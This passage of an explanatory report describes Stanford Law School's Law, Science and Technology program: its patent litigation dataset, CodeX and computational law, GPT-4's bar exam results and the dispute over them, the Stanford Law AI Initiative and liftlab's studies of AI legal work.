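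Lemley and Shawn Miller, a research fellow, led a team of law students who set out to classify every patent lawsuit filed in federal trial courts since 2000. For each plaintiff, the students read the complaint, looked up the patent's ownership records and searched the web. They then labeled the plaintiff as a company with products or as one of eleven types of non-practicing entity (NPE).

The first version covered about 55,000 lawsuits filed from 2000 to 2015. *Introduction to the Stanford NPE Litigation Dataset* (Miller, Aravind and colleagues, 2017), the project's first report, came out in October 2017. The team released a random sample of 20%, or just over 10,800 cases, while it worked on the rest. The sample shows overall trends well, with a margin of error that the team put at 3%, but it isn't much use for finding every case brought by a particular company.

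The main results appear in Stanford Law School's *Stanford NPE Litigation Database*:

- PAE lawsuits increased over the 16 years, while those by companies with products decreased.
- PAEs brought nearly 80% of software patent lawsuits.
- PAE lawsuits ended faster than others.
- Companies with products won more often than PAEs.

The sample also helped with a counting problem. In 2011 Congress made it harder to sue many unrelated companies in a single patent case, so a PAE that once filed one lawsuit might have to file ten. This could make PAEs look more active even if they were suing the same number of companies. But the rise began before 2011, so the new rule can't be its only cause.

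The last two results fit the common complaint that trolls bring weak claims and settle them cheaply. According to the law school's 2010 announcement, a patent case cost each side an average of $5 million in legal fees, so a defendant may well prefer to settle even a bad claim. But the figures don't prove the complaint, because win rates usually include only cases that courts decide, and strong claims can settle quickly too.

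The team planned to release the full set in late 2017 but didn't publish the first large part, covering 43,000 lawsuits filed from 2007 to 2017, until May 2019. Stanford Law School's *Welcome to the Stanford NPE Litigation Database* now offers registered users data on nearly 70,000 lawsuits filed through 2020. Unified Patents' *Developer Update* reports that the company added 22,437 of the cases to its own database and that 55.5% of those involved an NPE.

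The Charles Koch Foundation and Lex Machina sponsor the project. Lex Machina grew out of an earlier LST database, the clearinghouse, which is no longer at the law school. The newer database has stayed there.

### What it means to be part of LST

The January 2009 CIS page directs readers to LST for information about four other centers: CodeX and the centers for e-commerce, the biosciences and transatlantic technology law. In June 2026 the LLM page listed CIS and these four, with the commerce center under its new name, and added the IP Litigation Clearinghouse.

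The LLM page refers to the clearinghouse in the future tense, so someone probably wrote that entry before the December 2008 launch. But the page lists the commerce center under a name it adopted after January 2009. The law school seems to have updated one entry but not the other, so the page is weak evidence that all six units are still active.

In April 2026, LST's own page described the patent dataset and the Juelsgaard Intellectual Property and Innovation Clinic under "Programs and Centers", though neither is among the six units on the LLM page. Stanford Law School's *Programs, Centers, and Projects* distinguishes programs that prepare students from centers for faculty research, but CIS has "center" in its name and calls itself a program.

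A center that belongs to LST shares some events, staff and fundraising with it. According to Stanford Law School's *LST Affiliates Program*, membership fees support work across the centers "currently housed within the program". One membership covers both CodeX's conference and the digital economy conference, and Vogl runs both LST and CodeX from day to day. Because membership is shared, small centers don't each have to find their own corporate members.

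The centers otherwise act largely on their own. Greely and van Schewick direct research in their own fields, and there is no sign that they need Lemley's approval. CIS also has its own funding rules and accepts only unrestricted gifts, while LST offers paying members a chance to comment on research and programs. CIS lists the law school's budget, donors, foundations, legal fees and settlements among its income sources, but not LST membership fees.

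The Juelsgaard clinic is further from LST's control. Malone directs it along with the school's other legal clinics, so it most likely answers to the clinical program. Its students represent nonprofits, groups of technologists and sometimes individual inventors or start-ups. They go to court, file briefs in other people's cases and comment on proposed federal rules. Stanford Law School's *Affiliated Organizations* lists AI regulation, online speech, privacy and cybersecurity among the clinic's subjects. No document identifies it as the official successor of the Cyberlaw Clinic, but a Stanford student who wants to represent clients in internet cases would probably now go there.

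## CodeX, the AI Initiative and the move toward artificial intelligence

LST took up AI mostly through CodeX, a joint venture of the law school and Stanford's computer science department. Its researchers were writing legal rules as computer programs long before ChatGPT. Much of the law school's newer work on AI belongs to the Stanford Law AI Initiative instead.

### How CodeX began

CodeX probably started in 2005. It celebrated its twentieth anniversary in April 2025, according to Stanford Law School's *FutureLaw Conference Celebrates CodeX’s 20 Years of Legal-Tech Leadership*, and an older profile on the school's website also gives 2005. However, iiab.live's *Stanford CodeX Center*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, gives 2006, and Li, who profiled Vogl for the ABA Journal, gives 2008. The 2008 date is probably too late, because Lemley recalled in Stanford Law School's *A Positive Disruption*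 that work on the patent litigation database, which CodeX helped to build, started in 2006.

The accounts also name different founders. The anniversary article credits a team that included Vogl and the computer scientist Michael Genesereth. In 2010 The Stanford Daily called Joshua Walker, who ran the patent database, the founder of the "Stanford Center for Computers and Law (CodeX)". The Wikipedia copy lists all three men, which is most likely correct. Walker left to run Lex Machina, which may be why the later anniversary article omits him.

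Larry Kramer, then the law school's dean, wanted CodeX to do more than research. He wanted people to bring it their ideas for improving legal services and get help putting them into use. Lex Machina and Vogl's copyright company SIPX both grew out of CodeX projects.

### Writing a rule as logic

The center's main subject was computational law. In CodeX's *What is Computational Law?* (2021), Genesereth defined this as the automation of legal reasoning and gave the example of TurboTax, which applies tax rules to a user's figures and fills in the forms. A legal search service such as Westlaw doesn't count, because a person still has to read and apply the documents it finds.

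Genesereth, in *Computational Law*, used a small company to explain the method. The company doesn't allow managers to share an office with people they manage. In a simplified version, John manages Ken and Kat. John and Ken are in office 22, and Jill and Kat are in office 24. Besides these facts, the computer needs a definition of "officemate" and the rule itself:

$$\text{office}(X,Z) \land \text{office}(Y,Z) \land X \neq Y \rightarrow \text{officemate}(X,Y)$$

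$$\text{manages}(X,Y) \land \text{officemate}(X,Y) \rightarrow \text{illegal}(X,Y)$$

The first line means that two different people in the same office are officemates. The second means that it is illegal for managers to be officemates with people they manage. The program tries every combination of people and offices. With John as X, Ken as Y and office 22 as Z, it derives that John and Ken are officemates. Since John manages Ken, it then derives that this is illegal.

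The program can also work backwards and look for an arrangement that breaks no rule. Moving Ken to office 24 would solve the problem, because neither Jill nor Kat manages him. The same method can find rules that contradict each other. If the company also required everyone on one project to share a room, the manager of that project could not obey both rules.

A language model learns from a huge amount of text which words are likely to come next. Today's models would almost certainly answer the office question correctly from an ordinary email, without anyone writing the facts and rules in logic. But nothing guarantees that the model applied the rule, and its explanation may not match how it reached the answer. The logic program always gives the same answer to the same facts, and anyone can check each step. But if a programmer translates the rule wrongly, the program will make the same mistake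 every time.

Logic also handles vague words badly. Genesereth's example was a rule against vehicles in a park, which doesn't specify whether a skateboard or a baby stroller is a vehicle. His solution was to leave that decision to a person or avoid such rules. He also accepted that the method can't handle analogy, as when a judge compares a new case with old ones. It works best for rules that leave little to discretion, such as building codes. One of CodeX's first projects, under the legal scholar Harry Surden, was meant to put these codes into architects' software so that they would see violations while drawing. CodeX lacked the funding to finish it.

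### GPT-4 and the bar exam

Language models can handle vague wording, and by 2023 people at CodeX were testing them on legal work. In *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the whole Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers. Their affiliations included CodeX and Casetext, a legal technology company. Half of the exam's 400 points come from 200 multiple-choice questions, and the other half from six essays and two longer writing tasks.

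GPT-4 scored about 297 points, well above the passing mark everywhere that uses the exam. It beat human test takers in five of the seven multiple-choice subjects and averaged 4.2 out of 6 on the written tasks.

OpenAI advertised this as a score in the top 10% of test takers. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4’s bar exam performance*, found that the claim roughly held only for people who took the February exam in Illinois, most of whom had already failed in July. The percentile fell with stronger comparison groups:

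| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written part |
|---|---|---|---|
| July test takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

Martínez's abstract places GPT-4 in the 48th percentile overall among people who passed, instead of the 45th. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score but questioned how the researchers had graded the written part. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the researchers rejected the conclusion that GPT-4's performance was overstated.

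The criticism of the percentile applies more to OpenAI than to Katz and colleagues, who had mentioned the figure only in a footnote to an early draft, but the criticism of the grading applies directly to their study. Models have improved so much since then that GPT-4's exact rank no longer matters, but the dispute shows how much a percentile depends on the comparison group.

### Law as guidance for AI

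John Nay, a CodeX fellow, wanted to use law to make AI itself safer. *Law Informs Code* (Nay, 2022) starts from the problem that AI developers can't foresee every situation and specify the right action for each. People who draft contracts and statutes have the same problem. One of their solutions is a broad standard, such as a trustee's duty to act in someone else's interest, which also covers situations nobody foresaw.

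Nay proposed that AI systems learn from court opinions, statutes, contracts and legal experts how to interpret such open-ended instructions. They could also use public law as a record of what a society values. Genesereth had tried to keep vague terms away from the computer, but Nay thought AI most needed to learn how lawyers handle them. Nay also relied on machine learning rather than handwritten rules.

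One objection is that law partly reflects who had power when it was made. Slavery was once legal in much of the United States, and an AI system that took its values from the law of that time would have helped enforce it. Nay conceded that law is an imperfect summary of what citizens want, but argued that surveys, people hired to label situations as ethical, and the beliefs of AI developers are worse alternatives because they have less democratic authority.

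That is a reasonable answer in a democracy, but it leaves two gaps. Lying to a friend is usually legal, so a system that only follows the law could still behave badly. And a company that offers the same system in many countries has to choose which country's law it should follow.

### FutureLaw in 2026

CodeX held its thirteenth annual FutureLaw conference on April 16, 2026. The theme was AI agents, and in particular who is accountable for what they do. David Freeman Engstrom and Natalie Anne Knowlton, of the law school's center on the legal profession, opened with a talk on the future of the law firm. Other sessions covered AI in the courtroom and whether traditional firms can compete with new ones built around AI.

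One panel returned to computational law. According to Stanford Law School's *Stanford’s FutureLaw Explores What Comes Next as AI Reshapes the Law* (2026), it asked whether "reasoning models", which work through a problem in steps before answering, can support the formal analysis that law often requires. Nay, by then chief executive of the company Norm Ai, also spoke at the conference.

More than 600 people joined the hackathon earlier that week, up from about 400 in 2025. One winning team built a tool that searches the internet for earlier images similar to a given work and assesses whether there is a copyright problem. Another entered a project to help victims of online harassment collect evidence that a court would accept, and won the Midpage Challenge, which appears to be named after one of the companies Vogl advises.

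That year's CodeX Prize went to Daniel Ho of the Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab), which works with federal, state and local agencies to design and test technology for government. He won for his papers on public agencies' use of AI and on the false legal facts that language models generate. RegLab is not listed among the centers on LST's degree page, so CodeX was honoring AI research done elsewhere in the law school.

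### The Stanford Law AI Initiative

RegLab and CodeX belong to the Stanford Law AI Initiative, which coordinates AI research, teaching and outreach across the law school. The Initiative existed by September 15, 2025, when the school announced a new lab as part of it. Law360's *Stanford Law School Names Executive Director Of AI Initiative* says the Initiative was introduced after the lab launched, but the school's announcement is better evidence.

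The Initiative's co-chairs are Nathaniel Persily, who also has a courtesy appointment in political science, and Julian Nyarko, a senior fellow at HAI. In early 2026 Stanford Law School appointed Irene Liu as the Initiative's executive director. She had advised the California Senate on AI, worked as a lawyer at the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, and held senior posts at several technology companies. The Initiative's published team list does not show LST's director or executive director in a leading role.

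On September 3, 2026, the Initiative and the school's executive education program announced the Stanford Legal Engineering Academy. About 50 lawyers, executives and other leaders will come to Stanford for two weeks in summer 2027. They will learn to plan how their organizations use AI, set rules for it, redesign work around it and build simple applications. They won't need to know how to code. About a dozen people, including some from AI companies and large law firms, are helping to develop the curriculum, according to Stanford Law School's *The Rise of Legal Engineering*.

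The academy doesn't compete directly with LST's year-long degree for lawyers from abroad. Still, the school gave the new program on law and technology to the Initiative when it could have given it to LST.

### liftlab

The new lab in the September 2025 announcement was the Legal Innovation through Frontier Technology Lab, or liftlab. Nyarko is its faculty director and Megan Ma its executive director. Ma came from LST. Pear VC's *Megan Ma* lists her as assistant director of both LST and CodeX, and by April 2025 the law school called her associate director of both. CodeX still lists her as a research fellow.

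Nyarko said in *When AI Outperforms Law Professors*, a Stanford Law School interview with Liu, that he and Ma had met many law firms and companies that were excited about AI, but "no one really knew what works." Much of liftlab's research is therefore about evaluation. In one project, the lab compared two ways for experts to judge AI's legal work, scoring a document against a checklist and choosing the better of two documents. Choosing worked much better for the tasks in the study, which suggests that lawyers can recognize good work more easily than they can define it.

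Nyarko also described an informal test of contract drafting. The lab asked Anthropic's Claude Opus to write a company charter from a short summary of an investment deal. The charter looked fine to Nyarko, but a colleague who specializes in venture financing called it "total trash, basically". The lab then gave the model standard industry templates and a more structured procedure. After about a week of adjustments, several experts thought the contracts were high quality. Nyarko stressed that this was anecdotal.

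The lab also builds tools. One uses thousands of court opinions to warn lawyers about contract wording that has often led to disputes. Another is a voice agent that interviews people in their preferred language when they want help from the law school's immigration clinic. Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford Launches Liftlab For Legal AI Research* also lists a project that tries to reduce racial bias in language models by switching off the neurons that contribute to it.

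liftlab's founding advisors include several law firms and Harvey, which sells AI to lawyers, according to Stanford Law School's *Stanford Law Unveils liftlab, a Groundbreaking AI Initiative* (2025). The lab needs such contacts to learn how lawyers use AI. Ma has called it a "neutral space" for testing AI tools, and the school describes its academic mission as independent. Still, a favorable result for one of Harvey's products would deserve more scrutiny than one for a company with no connection to the lab.

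### AI against law professors

liftlab's best-known study tested AI as a tutor. Nyarko had given his contracts students an AI tutor in 2024, but his team had to monitor every conversation and correct its mistakes. He wanted to know whether newer models could work without that supervision.

In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, published in May 2026, Stone, Salinas and colleagues recruited 16 American law professors who taught contracts from the same textbook. The professors wrote 40 questions that a student might ask after class, then answered one another's questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, which answers from documents a user supplies, also answered them. The professors then saw pairs of answers, without knowing who or what had written them, and chose the better one.

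In 2,918 comparisons, the judges preferred the AI answers to the professors' answers about 75% of the time. The models did about as well as the best professor in the group. The judges flagged 3.5% of AI answers and 12.1% of human ones as potentially harmful to a student's learning. The paper has 21 authors, probably including all sixteen participants.

AI answers are often longer and sound more confident, which could have swayed the judges. The researchers matched the AI answers to the length and structure of the human ones, according to Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study*. Nyarko said features of the writing still explained part, but not all, of the advantage. He thought the AI answers were often more complete, with exceptions the professors had left out.

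To imitate office hours, the team gave the professors limited time and did not let them look anything up. A professor with an afternoon to prepare might do better. But the AI systems were from 2025, and the gap between AI and professors grew when the team later tested newer models. For those later tests, the team used another AI system as the judge, after checking that it agreed with the human judges.

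The study did not measure whether students learned more. Nyarko cited separate research in which students who used AI on one problem gave up sooner on the next, when they no longer had it. He recommends AI tutors for short questions but not for homework. He said a differently designed study by his colleague Lisa Ouellette had found weaker results in intellectual property, one of LST's main fields.

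### LST among the Initiative's affiliates

Stanford Law School lists thirteen organizations affiliated with the AI Initiative in alphabetical order, including LST, CodeX, CIS, liftlab, RegLab and the Juelsgaard clinic. CodeX and CIS appear as centers within LST on its degree page, but the Initiative's list places all three at the same level.

Being on the list is weak evidence of how much a group works on AI. The thirteen groups also include the law library and centers for corporate governance and racial justice. The entry for CIS doesn't mention AI, and LST's entry mentions it once, as an example of an emerging technology. LST's centers for the biosciences, the digital economy and transatlantic technology law are not on the list.

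LST has arguably turned to AI, but little of its organized activity in the field takes place outside CodeX, one of its centers. CodeX was trying to automate legal reasoning years before most lawyers took an interest in AI, and it took up the subject as much because of Genesereth and the computer science department as because of LST. Lemley, LST's director, now writes often about AI and copyright, but those papers are his own research.

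Since 2025 the school has put its new AI lab, executive director and training program in the Initiative rather than in LST. The Initiative also covers health care, civil rights and corporate governance, which would not fit easily in a program that grew out of internet and patent law. AI has therefore outgrown LST more than it has turned LST into an AI program, although much of the school's AI work was never part of LST.

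CodeX now has a place in both, since nothing suggests that it left LST when it joined the Initiative.
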